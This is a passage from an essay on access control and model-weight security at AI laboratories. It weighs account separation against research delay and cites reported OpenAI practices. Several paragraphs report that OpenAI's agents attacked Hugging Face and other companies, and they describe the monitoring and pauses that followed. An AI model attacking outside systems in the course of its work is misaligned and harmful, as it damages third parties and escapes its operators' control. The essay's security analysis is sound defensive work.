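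Yi also warns against too much separation. In his hypothetical company, a large product has three accounts and a small product that nobody is actively developing has one. He supports these choices with examples and doesn't measure how much time permission sets save.

### A researcher borrows a checkpoint

Suppose the invented laboratory has an account per model, and a researcher who works on one older model wants to start a training run from a checkpoint of another:

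1. At noon on Monday, she finds out who owns the other account and asks for access, giving the checkpoint's name, her reason and an end date.
2. The owner approves the request on Tuesday morning.
3. That afternoon, an access engineer lets her training job's role read the bucket and changes the bucket's policy to admit that role.
4. She submits the job. It waits three hours for GPUs, then fails because it can't read the checkpoint.
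5. On Wednesday, she tries to find out why. The job's role, the bucket policy, the encryption key's policy or a guardrail policy could have blocked the request, and two of the four are in an account she can't open. She asks the access engineer, who discovers that the key's policy doesn't allow her job's role.
6. The engineer corrects it, and the job finally loads the checkpoint on Wednesday evening.

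We can assume this takes five hours of her own time, most of it on the failed job. In a shared research account, she could probably have started the run on Monday.

If each of the 200 researchers goes through this once a month, the laboratory loses

200 × 12 × 5 = 12,000 hours a year,

or the work of 6.7 full-time researchers. That is more than four times the work of setting up 160 accounts by hand. Once a month is a guess, but it suggests that a laboratory should worry more about how often people need to cross a boundary than about how many accounts the platform team has to run.

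Keeping the weights in their own account, alongside a shared research account, does better by this measure. If only 20 people need to use the frontier model and each makes one such request a month, the requests take 1,200 hours a year.

Some of the delay is avoidable. One template could change the role, bucket and key policies together. Before a job joins the queue for GPUs, a small test program could use the job's role to read one file, so the researcher would learn about a missing permission within seconds.

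The access team may still be slow because it has other work. AWS notes that a central operations team can delay projects because it has a different backlog from the application team. AWS suggests self-service portals, and permissions boundaries that let teams safely create some roles themselves.

### When people stop waiting

The access engineer in this example might admit her team's whole account, so that nobody there has to ask again. As before, letting in a second team of 20 would raise the yearly chance of losing the frontier model from 18% to 33% if nobody removed the exception. An exception that expired after a day would add less than one percentage point, even if every intruder waited in the laboratory's systems for 14 days.

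A researcher with temporary access to a checkpoint might keep a copy in her own account in case she needs it again. When her access to the original expires, the copy remains, and everyone who can read files in her account can take it. Yi recommends keeping large files such as model parameters in one bucket that several accounts can read.

The third way around a slow process is to work outside the official systems, where the laboratory can't calculate the blast radius because it doesn't know what is there. METR tries to minimize friction for work with less sensitive data, but its stolen key still came from a researcher's personal cloud machine. Convenient official systems may therefore reduce this kind of work without ending it.

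People can also weaken a boundary by changing the tools inside it. OpenAI employees often modified the isolated environments in which researchers test models, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems, according to three people familiar with the company's practices cited in a Reuters report in NDTV, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

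Deadlines make all of this more likely. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible to release the models on time. An access engineer who gets that answer from executives is unlikely to delay a run for two days over one policy.

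### Restricted projects at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried limiting projects to named staff. It had been tightening its security since 2024 and sped this up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a summary of a Financial Times article.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) gives more detail from the same article, which relied on unnamed people close to the company. Under a system called "tenting", only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it with one another. OpenAI used tenting for its o1 model and other projects. The restrictions reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

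One person told the Financial Times that at OpenAI "you either had everything or nothing" at first. OpenAI later gave more people access to only the parts they needed. So the complaint was at least partly that the compartments were too crude, and the company seems to have eased it by making permissions more precise while keeping the boundaries. This supports defining roles carefully within a few accounts at least as much as it supports creating more accounts.

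The restrictions evidently didn't cover everything. Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had stored most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights.

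This arrangement for code is roughly like keeping a strict weights account beside a shared research account, and it has the same weakness. The security company Hacktron AI says three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository.

AI companies have reasons to accept some of that risk. NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts employees and encourages the creativity behind breakthroughs. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense.

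OpenAI did sacrifice some speed that summer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first. In August, a senior executive also reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

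OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, so they may interrupt a harmless run. After the September incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its models for another 11 days, until October 1, according to Exame.

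These delays are much better documented than the 2025 complaints, but they don't show how much delay an extra account causes. OpenAI was isolating models that had attacked other companies, and it changed its networks, monitoring and permissions at the same time. A laboratory that only moves its checkpoints to another account should expect much less disruption.

### Faster approvals

A strict split causes less friction if most access requests take minutes. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes an internal tool called AccessManager that suggests a narrow role for the resource an employee needs, so staff rely less on broad roles. People still approve the requests. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* adds that the tool grants access for a limited time and that access to unreleased weights requires approval from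 several people. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company requires two people to authorize access to its weights.

The invented laboratory could combine these ideas. Suppose that 90% of its 2,400 yearly requests are for older models. A program approves those automatically if the person belongs to a research team, and each takes 15 minutes of the researcher's time. The other 240 requests, for the frontier model, still need two people's approval and take five hours. The total is

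2,160 × 0.25 + 240 × 5 = 1,740 hours a year,

or about one full-time researcher instead of 6.7.

Automatic approval also helps a thief, because someone with a stolen session can request an older model and get it in minutes. The blast radius is therefore almost as large as if the researcher had standing access, although old permissions still disappear and every request leaves a record. The laboratory could also limit each person to one new model a day, which would slow a thief down and rarely bother a researcher. Automatic approval with this limit seems acceptable for models worth 10 points each, but the frontier model needs an approver who asks questions.

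The times in these calculations are assumptions, which a laboratory can replace with figures from its own request and job records. It should measure the delay from the first request to the first job that successfully loads the file. In the example above, the owner's approval took less than half of the delay, and timing only approvals would have missed the failed job and the day of debugging. The laboratory should also count the exceptions still in place after their end dates and the stray checkpoints that its searches find, because a rise in either may mean that researchers have stopped waiting for access.
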